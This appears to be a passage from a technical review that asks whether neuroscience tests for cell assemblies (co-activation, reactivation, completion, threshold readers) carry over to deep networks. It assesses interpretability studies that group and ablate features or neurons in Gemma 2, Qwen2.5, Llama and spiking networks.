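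The rat recordings could also show whether readers distinguish between members of the same assembly. Pompili and colleagues measured readers' responses to every available combination of members, but used them to study how the response changed with the share of members that were active. The same data could be used to compare combinations of equal size, such as A and B with A and C.

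## Which of these tests can be run on a deep network?

Researchers studying a trained network avoid many of the practical obstacles that neuroscientists face, because they can read every activation, repeat an input exactly and set any neuron to any value. But some tests for cell assemblies depend on features that most deep networks lack, such as activity that continues without input and connections between members of the same group.

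### Co-activation

The test for co-activation can be run almost unchanged on a deep network, with each column in the table of activations representing an image or a text token instead of a time bin. Data are also easier to get than from brain recordings. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and about 1.43 million tokens would lower the Marchenko–Pastur bound to 1.21, the same as for 100 neurons and 10,000 bins.

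*Rare Events, Real Signals* describes a pairwise version of the test on a spiking network trained to sort images into 100 categories. The network processes each image in four time steps, so 10,000 test images gave each neuron a record of 40,000 entries. The researchers measured how consistently neurons in successive layers fired in the same step, and compared the results with 150 circular shifts of the records. Depending on the layers, 7% to 14% of pairs had correlations more than four standard deviations above the shifted average. The researchers also scrambled the network's weights, a control that no animal experiment allows. Much of the correlation structure disappeared, so it depended on what the network had learned.

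An ordinary feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, gives the same activations every time it receives the same input. The earlier check for stimulus effects, which compares two neurons across different presentations, would give exactly the same correlation as comparing them within a single presentation. All the co-activation within a layer therefore comes from the input.

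The choice of inputs also affects whether neurons seem to be active together more often than chance predicts. Suppose 10% of the texts are computer code, and two neurons are each active on a random half of those texts and on nothing else. Each is active on 5% of all texts, so chance predicts that both will be active on 0.25%. Both are in fact active on 2.5%, ten times as many, even though their activity is unrelated within the code texts. Shuffling activations only among texts of the same type would remove this excess. If a group is still active together more often than this stricter control predicts, its neurons must have more in common than responding to code.

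### Reactivation without sleep

Observed reactivation has no direct counterpart in most deep networks. A rat's hippocampus stays active during sleep, but a language model computes nothing until it receives text.

The simplest substitute is to find groups on one set of texts and measure their activation strength on another. This is a good test of recurrence. But the new texts again give the neurons a shared input, so the test is closer to showing a mouse the same film twice than to recording a mouse asleep.

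A language model can run freely, writing text from a minimal prompt and taking each new token as its next input. But giving the saved text to the same model later would produce the same activations, so if a group linked to legal language returns during free running, that shows only that the model wrote about law. A model also has no equivalent of sleep before and after a task unless something in the model changes. Reading a document doesn't change the weights, so once the document is no longer in the model's input, free-running activity has the same statistics as before. To use explained variance, researchers would have to train the model on the document between two periods of free running.

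Recurrent networks come closer to the original test. Their neurons receive input from the network's own previous state, so activity can continue after the outside input stops. Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, trained such networks to track an animal's position from its velocity alone, while random noise disturbed the neurons. They showed mathematically that a near-optimal network does two things at each step. It shifts its state to match the animal's movement, and it corrects for noise by moving towards states that were common during the task. Without velocity input, only the correction and the noise remain:

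Δ*r* = *σ*² ∇log *p*(*r*) Δ*t* + √2 *σ* *η*

Here *r* is the state of the whole network, *p*(*r*) is how often that state occurs during the task, *σ* is the size of the noise, Δ*t* is the time step and *η* is a random disturbance. The gradient ∇log *p*(*r*) points towards more common states. The √2 comes from assuming that the noise's variance doubles at rest. In the long run, a network that follows this equation visits each state as often as it did during the task.

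The simulation results were largely consistent with this. At rest, the positions decoded from the network covered the arena much as they had during the task, though less evenly. When the simulated animal had stayed in a ring around the center during the task, the positions decoded at rest stayed there too. In random networks, resting activity did not match task activity. Networks trained and run without noise also returned to task states, but each run covered fewer of them.

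This result weakens reactivation as evidence that a group is a functional unit. The networks were not trained to produce offline activity and had no recordings of past experience to replay. Task states returned because the networks had learned to correct errors. The mathematics also describes the whole network's state, and a group could reactivate with that state without having any effect of its own.

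### Why completion fails within a layer

Forced reactivation is easier in a deep network than in an animal. Researchers can copy the exact activations that a group had on one input and insert them while the network processes another. They don't have to wonder, as they would with pulses of light in an animal, whether they have reproduced the original pattern. But if the whole group is in one layer, driving some of its members cannot activate the others.

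The reason is in the formula for the layer, *h* = *f*(*Wx*). Here *x* is the list of inputs, *W* is the table of weights, and *f* is a nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately. The activation of neuron *i* is

*hᵢ* = *f*(*Wᵢ*₁*x*₁ + *Wᵢ*₂*x*₂ + …)

No other entry of *h* appears on the right-hand side, so setting some entries by hand leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose two neurons both have weights of 1 and 1. Their activations are equal on every input, so they are perfectly correlated. If the inputs are 2 and 1, both activations are 3, and if a researcher sets the first to zero, the second stays at 3. The MLP neurons in Llama use a slightly more complicated formula that multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, but it too contains only *x* and the weights.

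In a layer whose neurons don't connect to each other, every group fails the completion test, including groups that do an important job together, so failing is no evidence against any particular group. Some layers do connect their neurons indirectly, for example by keeping only the largest activations and setting the rest to zero. But raising one neuron's activation in these layers can only push others out, not recruit them.

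### Where recruitment can occur

Recruitment requires a path from the driven neurons to the others. In a transformer, the available paths depend on the layer and the token. If a researcher drives an MLP neuron in layer 5 at the tenth token, the possibilities are:

| Other MLP neurons | Can their activations change? |
|---|---|
| Layers 1–5, same token | No |
| Layer 6 onwards, same token | Yes, through the running state |
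| Layer 6 onwards, later tokens | Yes, through attention |
| Layers 1–5, later tokens | Only if the model writes a different token as a result |

The direct effect on a later neuron is easy to estimate. If the driven neuron has activation *a* and output vector *v*, and the later neuron has input weights *w*, the driven neuron adds *a* × (*w*·*v*) to the later neuron's input. Here *w*·*v* is the sum of the products of matching entries. If *w*·*v* is 0.5 and the researcher raises *a* by 2, the later neuron's input rises by 1. This estimate leaves out the changes that the layers in between make to the state, and the rescaling that most transformers apply before each block.

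Researchers could run a one-way completion test on a group that spans several layers, such as the six "an" neurons in Llama. They would activate the members in the earliest layers, on text that does not normally activate the group, and check whether the later members become active. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a later neuron that responds to earlier ones could be a reader of the group instead of a member. Members of a cortical assembly can excite one another in both directions, which helps to distinguish members from readers, but influence in a feed-forward network runs only from earlier layers to later ones.

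In a recurrent network, the new state is *f*(*Wx* + *Uh*), where *h* is the previous state and *U* contains the weights between the neurons, so driving some neurons can recruit others in the same layer at the next step. The same can happen in a transformer that reuses one layer several times, because neurons driven in the first pass can affect others in that layer in the second.

An engineer could write out those repeated passes as separate layers with identical weights without changing the output. The same recruitment would then look like ordinary feed-forward influence. Treating a neuron's copies as one neuron is reasonable because they share weights, but a completion test on such a network depends on that choice.

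### Attention as associative memory

Attention can complete patterns in a precise mathematical sense. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version of Hopfield's network whose units can take any value. It compares its current state with every stored pattern and replaces the state with a weighted average of the patterns:

*ξ*new = *X* softmax(*βX*ᵀ*ξ*)

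Here *ξ* is the state and the columns of *X* are the stored patterns. The softmax function turns the similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and *β* controls how strongly the best match dominates.

Suppose the network stores the earlier six-unit pattern, *p* = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), and a second pattern, *q* = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). The cue is again *p* with units 3 and 6 wrong. Its similarity score is 2 with *p* and −2 with *q*. If *β* is 1, the weights on *p* and *q* are 0.98 and 0.02, so a single update almost restores *p*. If *β* is 0.41, the weights are 0.84 and 0.16. All six signs are correct after one update, but units 2 and 5, where the patterns differ, reach only 0.67 and −0.67. Repeated updates would shrink those two values further, until the state settled on the average of the two patterns.

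The lower value of *β*, 1/√6, is the one that attention would use for vectors of six numbers. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers derived from the running state. It compares the query with the keys and averages the values, giving most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update of their network is the same calculation, with the query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns. According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), the match is exact for a single head with identity projection matrices, which make the query, key and value copies of the original vectors. An ordinary head also transforms the retrieved vector, so its output need not resemble the cue.

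Attention heads often average over many patterns instead of retrieving one. Ramsauer and colleagues counted the tokens needed to make up 90% of a head's attention weight in BERT, an early language model from Google. In the lower layers, many heads spread that 90% over more than half of the tokens.

None of this makes a group of MLP neurons an assembly. The stored patterns are the keys of the tokens in the current text, and the model computes new ones for every text. Recall compares the whole query with whole keys, and no entry in the query excites another. Activating half of a neuron group could change a query in a later layer, and the retrieved information could then activate other neurons, but the memory does not store the group. The theory comes closest to describing neurons in a layer whose stored patterns are learned and fixed, where each pattern corresponds to the weights of one hidden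 neuron and recall therefore favors a single neuron over its competitors.

Later work also describes the link in limited terms. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes it as useful for understanding memory within a sequence, but notes that the network has no paths from one stored pattern to another. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of how closely artificial networks match biology, calls the connection with cortical memory only a functional analogy. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives attention as a limiting case of a broader family of Hopfield networks, and uses that family to design a transformer that shares attention scores across layers. Those scores measure how well tokens match, not the activity of a neuron group.

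### Readers with a threshold

Any later neuron in a deep network can serve as a reader, and so can the model's output. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as a joint effect. Suppose five inputs of size 1 feed a unit that outputs max(0, sum − 3):

| Active inputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the inputs' separate effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

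No input has any effect alone, but four or five together do, so the output exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Pompili and colleagues looked for the same kind of excess in rats. Their index divides the excess by the predicted response, which is zero here, so the index is undefined, but the excess alone shows the same thing. The group also passes their test of leaving out the most influential member, since any four inputs still produce an output of 1.

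But the five inputs in this example need not be an assembly, since they might never be active together on a real input. Any five inputs with the same weights would produce the same excess, because it comes from the threshold. The excess is evidence for a particular group only if matched groups show less of it. These should have the same number of neurons, similar activations and a similar total weight on the reader, but no tendency to be active together.

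Co-activation does affect how often the reader responds. If each of the five neurons is independently active on 10% of inputs, at least four will be active, and the reader will respond, on only 0.046% of inputs. If all five are always active together, the reader will respond on 10% of inputs, more than 200 times as often. The group could therefore matter a lot in normal operation even if it has no more effect than a random group when researchers activate it directly.

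When all five inputs are active, removing any one lowers the output by 1, but removing all five lowers it by only 2, rather than the sum of the separate losses, 5. Switching the group off therefore has less effect than the sum of its members' effects, even though switching it on has more.

The neuroscience test compares A and B firing once each with A firing twice. The equivalent in a deep network is to compare two neurons at their normal activation with one at double its activation. A standard artificial neuron gives the same output in both cases if the total weighted input is the same. For example, one weighted input of 4 has the same effect as four of 1. A difference can appear only if the signals first pass through other nonlinear steps, such as neurons whose response to one input levels off. A positive result would then be evidence about the whole route from the group to the reader.

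*Rare Events, Real Signals* reports that a neuron in a spiking network was more likely to fire when more of its partners in the previous layer were active, much as in mouse V1. The neurons' built-in thresholds and the way the researchers chose the partners make this result likely. A more informative finding is that neurons reliably carried information about an image's category only when many partners were active together, which was rare. The researchers have not yet tested the groups by disturbing them.

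### Completing a picture

Some vision networks can fill in a missing part of an image, which is easy to confuse with completing a neuron group. *Seeing What Is Not There* (Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2026) tested whether networks detect illusory shapes. The images contained black figures with pieces missing, arranged so that people see, for example, a white pentagon among them. The figures supplied 70–90% of the pentagon's outline, and the rest was blank.

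The researchers trained several versions of a network on ordinary geometric shapes. The full version also learned to outline the hidden parts of partly covered objects. They counted an illusory shape as detected if the network's outline closely matched the one people see:

| Version of the network | Illusory shapes detected |
|---|---|
| Full version | 27.8% |
| Without training on hidden parts | 13.3% |
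| Without "lateral" connections | 15.7% |
| Without "top-down" connections | 3.3% |

All four versions found about 95–97% of real shapes, so the differences do not come from a general weakness at detecting shapes.

The network is entirely feed-forward, although the names of its connections suggest neurons that excite their neighbors or send feedback to earlier areas. The lateral connections skip over some layers. The top-down ones are later layers that enlarge a coarse map of the image to its original size. Removing them probably deprived the network of information about the image as a whole. The researchers also trained each version separately, so the table does not show the effect of removing connections from a trained network. When they kept the early layers fixed during training, the full version detected 61.8% of illusory shapes and the differences between versions became very small.

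Salvatella and colleagues judged completion by the outline the network produced and did not drive any neurons. To test a neuron group, researchers would give the network a blank image, set half of the group to the values it has for a whole shape, and check whether the other half changes. If the whole group were in one feed-forward layer, the other half would not change, even in a network that detected every illusory shape.

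### Networks built to form assemblies

The original tests apply to networks whose neurons excite one another and learn by Hebb's rule. *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support* (Garagnani, 2024) describes a network of six connected areas, each with 625 excitatory and 625 inhibitory cells. It was trained on 3,000 presentations of patterns that activated 19 cells in each of the two outer areas. Twelve assemblies formed, and no two shared more than about 5% of their cells. Once active, an assembly could stay active indefinitely without input.

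A researcher could stimulate half of such an assembly and check whether the rest becomes active, or check whether the assembly becomes active again without a stimulus. However, the connections are sparse, so even a fully active assembly does not recover its whole original pattern. In one of the outer areas, one assembly reactivated only two or three of the 19 cells in that pattern.

Newer models of this type are closer to the brain's anatomy. *From cortical and white matter structure to meaning* (Tomasello, Rezaki and colleagues, 2026) simulated 15,000 neurons in 12 areas, with connections between areas taken from brain scans. Assemblies for action words extended into the motor areas, and those for object words into the primary visual area. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar network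 on two shades of blue that activated overlapping sets of cells. One copy of the network then learned a single word for both shades, as in English, and another learned two words, as in Russian. Activity for the two shades was similar in the one-word copy and more distinct in the two-word copy, partly because the words had changed which neurons the shades shared. A model like this could show whether a method detects changes in an assembly's membership.

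A simpler approach is Assembly Calculus, which *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) uses to divide speech into segments and classify its sounds. In each area, only the *k* neurons with the strongest input fire at each step, and connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. Because this rule always produces a group of *k* active neurons, evidence for an assembly has to come from the same neurons firing again.

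Hebbian learning can also operate inside a language model. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that performs about as well as GPT-2-based transformers with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. Besides the weights it learns in training, the model has connections that change while it reads. In simplified form, when activity *Y* in neuron *i* precedes activity *X* in neuron *j*, the connection from *i* to *j* grows by *Y* × *X*. If both are 1, the connection grows by 1, so a later activity of 0.5 in neuron *i* adds 0.5 more to the input of neuron *j*. Recruitment can therefore develop within a single text.

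Kosowski and colleagues found individual connections that strengthened whenever the text was about a particular concept. This is evidence about pairs of neurons, but the same design could also test groups. Researchers could activate some neurons in a group before and after the model reads a relevant passage, and check each time whether the others become active. The neurons and trained weights would be the same both times, so any difference must come from what the model had just read.

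### Garagnani's argument about feed-forward networks

Garagnani claims that ordinary feed-forward networks, unlike assemblies, cannot keep two separately learned concepts active at once without confusing them. Such networks represent different items as overlapping patterns over the same neurons, so adding two patterns produces a blend. For example, in a network with one neuron each for green, yellow, apple and pear, a green apple and a yellow pear together activate the same four neurons as a yellow apple and a green pear. Assemblies avoid the problem because each item has mostly its own cells.

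Garagnani attributes the difference mainly to the learning rule. In the brain-like network, connections strengthen between cells that are active together and weaken between cells that are not, so each cell comes to respond to one item. Gradient descent spreads every error over many weights, and Garagnani argues that this leaves no neuron fully selective.

In the mathematical part of the argument, Garagnani points out that any pattern is the sum of infinitely many pairs of overlapping patterns. But it is also the sum of infinitely many pairs at right angles to each other, so removing the overlap does not remove the ambiguity. Whether a total is ambiguous depends on which patterns the network has learned. If it has learned only (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap, then a total of (1.6, 0.8) can only be one of each. The fruit example is ambiguous because two different pairs of learned patterns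 have the same total. A network with separate neurons for each combination of color and fruit would avoid this under either learning rule.

The simulation is also only a proof of concept. In the example, one assembly was already active without input when a stimulus activated a second. Both stayed active during the stimulus, but the second faded afterward. Garagnani did not train a feed-forward network on the same patterns for comparison. Garagnani also accepts that the cortex may use both kinds of code, since overlapping patterns make it easier to generalize between similar items.

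Transformers avoid much of the problem differently, by keeping a separate running state for each token. The patterns for "apple" and "car" need not share one vector, and attention can draw on both. Garagnani treats our ability to understand a sentence with both words as direct proof that the brain can activate both concepts together. Language models also handle such sentences, so by that standard they can activate both concepts together too.

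Overlap makes groups in a feed-forward network harder to test. If two groups of 30 neurons have ten in common, removing one group also removes a third of the other, and the resulting damage to the second group's function can be mistaken for the loss of the first group's function.

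## Do groups found by co-activation in trained networks survive intervention?

A few groups found by co-activation do survive intervention, but researchers have seldom checked. Several teams have grouped the parts of trained networks by their joint activity, and only some went on to remove or drive the groups. The most thorough study found groups in a language model that control particular answers, but other groups found by the same method had much less effect.

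### Early studies of units and groups

Researchers began by ablating single units in image classifiers. They wanted to know whether the most important units were the selective ones, which respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to the rest. A common index of selectivity is

(*μ*max − *μ*other) / (*μ*max + *μ*other)

where *μ*max is the unit's average activation for its favorite class and *μ*other is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1.

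In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's score on this selectivity index with the accuracy the network lost. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports little relationship between the two. Most units had little effect on accuracy, and the important ones were as likely to respond to a mixture of classes as to a single class. Another team measured the largest loss for any one class instead of the overall loss, and found a weak correlation with selectivity (about 0.22 in magnitude). Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

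This result is a reason not to infer a unit's function from what activates it, but it doesn't show that unimportant units do nothing. If several units can replace one another, removing any one of them will do little damage, as with the six "an" neurons in Llama. Barrett and colleagues also report that the total size of a unit's weights was among the best predictors of its importance. Anyone who ablates a group should therefore compare the effect with that of ablating random groups whose weights are about as large.

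Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, looked for groups directly. They trained networks with the same small architecture on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They mapped each network's units, placing them close together if they responded similarly to about 10,000 test images. Different classes activated different clusters. The clusters most active for a class often differed from those most selective for it.

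The team ablated single units and random halves of layers, which does not test the clusters as groups. However, the random ablations show that a random group can seem to have a specific function, because some classes are much easier to disrupt than others. In the network trained on Japanese characters, ablating a random half of the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one character and by only 0.4 points for another.

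Assemblies in Hebb's sense can also form in networks that learn by reducing errors. Homma (2019), in *Generation mechanism of cell assembly to store information about hand recognition*, simulated an infant learning to bring its hands into view. The network had 48 interconnected hidden units, and training adjusted the weights to reduce errors in the hands' positions. Within 5,000 steps, most connections between the hidden units had become inhibitory. After about 2.2 million steps, a few units began to excite one another while the others stayed mostly inactive.

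Homma estimated this assembly's function from how its outputs contributed to the hand movements, and concluded that it used almost only hand-related inputs to move the hands into view. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, because removing units from a recurrent network may change the activity of the remaining ones. A group's normal contribution therefore does not show how well the network would perform without it.

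*BEAN* (Gao, Ascoli and Zhao, 2019) built assemblies into ordinary feed-forward layers by adding a training penalty for each pair of neurons. The penalty is *A* × (*x* − *y*)², where *x* and *y* are the two activations and *A* measures how far the neurons have strong connections to the same targets in the next layer. Training can reduce it by making the activations more alike or by giving the neurons different targets. The resulting groups are active together and share targets because of the penalty, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such groups.

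### Linked features in Gemma

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped units by co-activation and intervened on the groups. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using sparse autoencoder features as units instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild a model's running state from a small number of active features. Each feature is a direction in that state and ideally represents a single concept. The team used 16,384 features for each layer.

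They found groups in five steps:

1. Give the model a prompt with three examples and a question, such as "The capital city of China is".
2. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
3. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations over the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
4. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, and any features left without links.
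5. Treat each connected set of features as a group, called a component.

A correlation of 0.9 is less demanding than it seems, because the prompt about China has only about 30 tokens. Two features that are active only at the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1. If two adjacent layers each have 30 features, and each feature is active at one random token out of 30, chance alone will produce about 30 perfect correlations between the layers. The running state also carries information from layer to layer, so a component may partly be the same information measured several times.

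The components recurred across prompts. The main China component was identical for prompts about the country's capital and currency, and the language components from prompts about China and Nigeria differed by only a few links. Some of this recurrence is unsurprising, since the prompts shared words.

Ablating each component and measuring the KL divergence showed that two or three components per prompt usually had a markedly larger effect than the others. Co-activation therefore narrowed the search, but belonging to a co-active group was not enough to predict a large effect.

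Removing the chosen components could have quite specific effects. The intact model gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid (39%) and Warsaw (10%), which are capitals of other countries. Without the capital-city component, the probability of "Beijing" fell to 6.4% and the most likely next word was "the".

However, the team had chosen the country components partly because ablating them changed the answers in this way, so the example shows that such components exist but does not independently test the grouping method. For translations and verbs, no single component worked as well, so the team combined several that had large effects.

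### Steering the answers

Steering is a harder test, because the altered model has to produce a particular wrong answer. The team ablated the component for something in the question and amplified a different component, raising each of its features by a fixed share of the highest activation seen earlier. For example, if they replaced the China component with the Nigeria one in a question about China's language, the model had to answer "English" to pass the test. They also worded the questions differently from the prompts they had used to find the components.

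The tasks covered three facts about ten countries, translations of eleven words into three languages, and five transformations of eight verbs. The "relation" is the kind of answer requested, such as a capital or a French translation.

| Task | Changing the country or word | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
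| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, where the success rates were 93%, 97% and 92%.

The 23% for verb relations is an average of very different results. Steering succeeded 81% of the time for a verb's first letter and 31% for capitalizing it, but never for synonyms, antonyms or past tenses. Choosing the best steering strength for each relation raised the success rate for past tenses only to about 3% and left synonyms and antonyms at zero. Deng and colleagues suggest that synonyms and antonyms depend too much on context for a fixed set of features to promote the right word, and that attention heads may handle these relations instead.

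The verb components were also the least specific. Ablating them lowered the model's accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, and on translation to 64%. Ablating the country components left accuracy on verbs at 100% and lowered accuracy on translation only to 93%. Many of the failed attempts to change a verb relation produced unintelligible or irrelevant text. A large KL divergence can therefore come from general damage to the model.

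Success depended heavily on how strongly the team amplified a component. They reported results at the best of 20 strengths for changing only the country or word, or only the relation, and at the best of a few pairs of nearby strengths for changing both. When they changed the country, success was 87% at a strength of 0.05, 96% at 0.10 and 84% at 0.15, but only 22% at 0.25. The 96% covers 270 combinations of country, replacement and fact, so a lucky choice among 20 strengths cannot explain it. But a researcher who tried only 0.25 might have concluded that the components had little to do with countries. Similarly, whether labeled CA1 cells evoked freezing in Roy and colleagues' mice depended on the frequency of the light pulses.

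### Is the group better than its best member?

For country facts, Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the most influential feature from each component.

| What the team changed | Whole components | Single features |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The whole component did better each time, which the team takes as evidence that a concept is spread over a population of features. But one feature was enough for most of the successes. The comparison also does not show that co-activation is a good way to choose the rest, since adding any other influential features might have helped as much.

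A fairer comparison would match each co-active group with a group of uncorrelated features that has the same number of features from each layer and similar individual effects. If the uncorrelated groups steered the model equally well, the advantage would come from the number of features and their separate effects. If the co-active groups steered it better, co-activation would provide information that the single-feature effects do not.

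### Modules in Qwen2.5

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons directly. They divided the MLP neurons in three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models into 5 to 20 modules. At the same time, they divided a collection of texts so that each module had its own neurons and its own texts. The 8,400 texts came equally from seven categories, including mathematics, coding and translation, and they used 7,000 of them to form the modules.

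They first measured each neuron's average activation on each text, ignoring its sign, and z-scored the results for each neuron. The algorithm then searched for the division into modules with the highest score. The score is the average activation of a module's neurons on its own texts, multiplied by the harmonic mean of the module sizes, a measure of balance. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts.

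Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have an activation of 1 on texts A and B and −1 on texts C and D, and neurons 3 and 4 do the opposite. If one module contains neurons 1 and 2 with texts A and B, and the other contains the rest, the average activation is 1. Each module has a size of 4, so the balance is 4 and the score is 1 × 4 = 4. Moving neuron 3 and text C into the first module lowers the average to 0.2 and the balance to 1.8, so the score falls to 0.36. The algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to the module that gives the highest score, and stops when no move raises the score.

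The method scored higher than five standard clustering methods, but on a measure it was designed to maximize. A more informative test used the 1,400 remaining texts. The team trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activation of each module. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was correct for 82.4% of the new texts, compared with 79.1% for the best of the other methods and about 14% for guessing.

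The modules therefore contain information about a text's subject, but the team did not ablate them, so the model may not use that information in the form the modules suggest. The team also did not compare the modules with a random division of the neurons. Averages over random groups might also predict the category fairly well, since the classifier can exploit small differences in those averages.

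The method also cannot return zero modules. It must assign every neuron to exactly one module, so it would return 15 modules even from shuffled activations. The neurons in each module would still tend to be more active on that module's texts, because the algorithm searches for divisions with that property. Running it on shuffled activations would show how much of the pattern in the real data could come from this search alone.

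Yu and colleagues call the modules "decoupled" because no neuron belongs to two of them and each responds mainly to its own set of texts. To test the stronger claim that the modules function independently, researchers could ablate the mathematics module and measure the damage to performance in mathematics and translation, then repeat this with equally large random sets of neurons from the same layers.

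### Retraining communities of weight matrices

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) groups modules in Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, a related model. Each module is a whole table of weights, such as one an attention layer uses to compute its queries. The paper groups modules by the skills for which they seemed important and does not measure co-activation.

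They first had ChatGPT 3.5 list which of 53 skills, such as working memory or empathy, each question in 174 test sets required. They then pruned each model separately for every test set, deleting the weights with the least estimated effect on its performance there. A table's importance for a test set was

(1 − change in accuracy) × share of its weights that survived

If pruning changed the accuracy by 10 percentage points and left 80% of a table's weights, the table's importance was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Tables that were important for similar skills were linked more strongly, and a clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into communities.

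The intervention was fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. The team trained only the tables in one community, using test sets that matched its skills. As a control, they trained an equal number of tables of the same types from one or two layers away. The community's weights changed more than the control set's, but training the community gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the tables gave the highest accuracy.

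Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in these models are more distributed than in the human brain. The study's matched control is a strength, but the experiment measures where new training helps, not which parts the model already uses. A community might be necessary for a skill without being the best place to improve it. Neighboring layers may also do similar work, so training the control tables could help nearly as much as training the community.

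### Correlated neurons in a spiking network

*Rare Events, Real Signals* has the most careful test of co-activation among these studies. Each group consists of a neuron and its partners in the previous layer. The paper uses a correlation measure that depends little on firing rate, and a pair's correlation had to exceed the average from circular shifts by more than four standard deviations.

About 7.8% of neuron pairs spanning two early layers passed the test, compared with 7% for middle layers and 13.9% for late ones. If the shuffled correlations follow a bell curve, only about 0.003% would pass by chance. For two layers of 7,500 neurons each, that is fewer than 2,000 pairs, whereas 7% is nearly 4 million. So the co-activation is real, although two neurons may pass only because they respond to similar images.

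Scrambling the trained weights is a better test of whether the groups depend on learning. In early and middle layers, the share of significantly correlated pairs hardly changed, but neurons lost their characteristic relationship with their partners, in which a neuron rarely fires until enough partners are active together. In deeper layers, coherent groups no longer formed. A large number of significant correlations is therefore not evidence of learned function, since a network with scrambled weights can have just as many.

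Deep layers may have lost their groups simply because too few neurons were still active. After the weights were scrambled, under 40% of neurons in some layers and under 10% in others fired often enough to analyze, compared with about 90% in the trained network. A drop that large would eliminate the groups whether or not they had a function.

The researchers also added noise to the images and altered them slightly to cause classification errors. These changes disrupted the relationship between neurons and their partners, especially in early and middle layers. But the changes affect the whole network, so they do not show what any one group contributes.

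The researchers have not yet disturbed the groups themselves, and the results could differ greatly depending on which of a neuron's partners are disturbed. Each neuron in this network receives direct input from only part of the previous layer, yet its group can include neurons outside that part. Silencing those partners would not change its firing, because they have no route to it. In the last pair of layers, neurons correlated significantly with about as large a share of unconnected neurons as of connected ones. A neuron and its partners can therefore pass a strict test of co-activation even when some of the partners cannot influence it.

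### Comparing the evidence

| Study | Members | Grouping rule | Shuffled or random control | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder features | Correlation above 0.9 between adjacent layers | None; compared with single features | Ablating and amplifying components | Steering usually worked for countries and translation, but failed for three of five verb relations |
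| Yu and colleagues | MLP neurons | High activation on the same texts | None; compared with other clustering methods | None | Modules predicted the category of new texts |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Tables of weights | Importance for similar skills | Random tables of the same types | Fine-tuning communities | No clear gain in accuracy over the random tables |
| *Rare Events, Real Signals* | Spiking neurons | Correlation with a neuron in the next layer | Circular shifts and scrambled weights | None on the groups | 7–14% of pairs were significant |

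None of these studies combines a shuffled control for co-activation with an ablation of the resulting groups. The Gemma experiment could be extended to do both. Researchers would shift each feature's activations along the prompt by a random amount and keep only components larger than those that form in the shifted data. Then, before looking at what any component seemed to represent, they would ablate each remaining one and, separately, a random set of features matched to it for number, layer and strength of activation. The share of components whose ablation did more damage than ablating their matched sets would show how often co-activation identifies a group that matters. In Llama, Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons by their estimated influence on the output instead of by their joint activity.

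## What happens when neuron groups in a language model are removed, isolated or partly kept?

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B that are necessary and sufficient for particular predictions, within the layers they span. Groups they built from activity alone worked much less well.

### Building groups from influence

The method starts with about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt *x*, the researchers take the model's most likely next token, *ŷ*, and score every MLP neuron at the prompt's last token:

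score = |*h* × ∂log *p*(*ŷ*|*x*)/∂*h*|

Here *h* is the neuron's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which the log probability of *ŷ* changes with *h*. Their product estimates how much the log probability would change if *h* were set to zero. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the score is 0.6, so removing the neuron should reduce the probability of *ŷ* to about *e*^(−0.6), or 0.55, of its original value.

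The score ignores signs, so a neuron that opposes the prediction can rank as highly as one that supports it. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) often saw neurons that depended on the same words but pushed the output in opposite directions, and they designed their own grouping method to keep such neurons apart.

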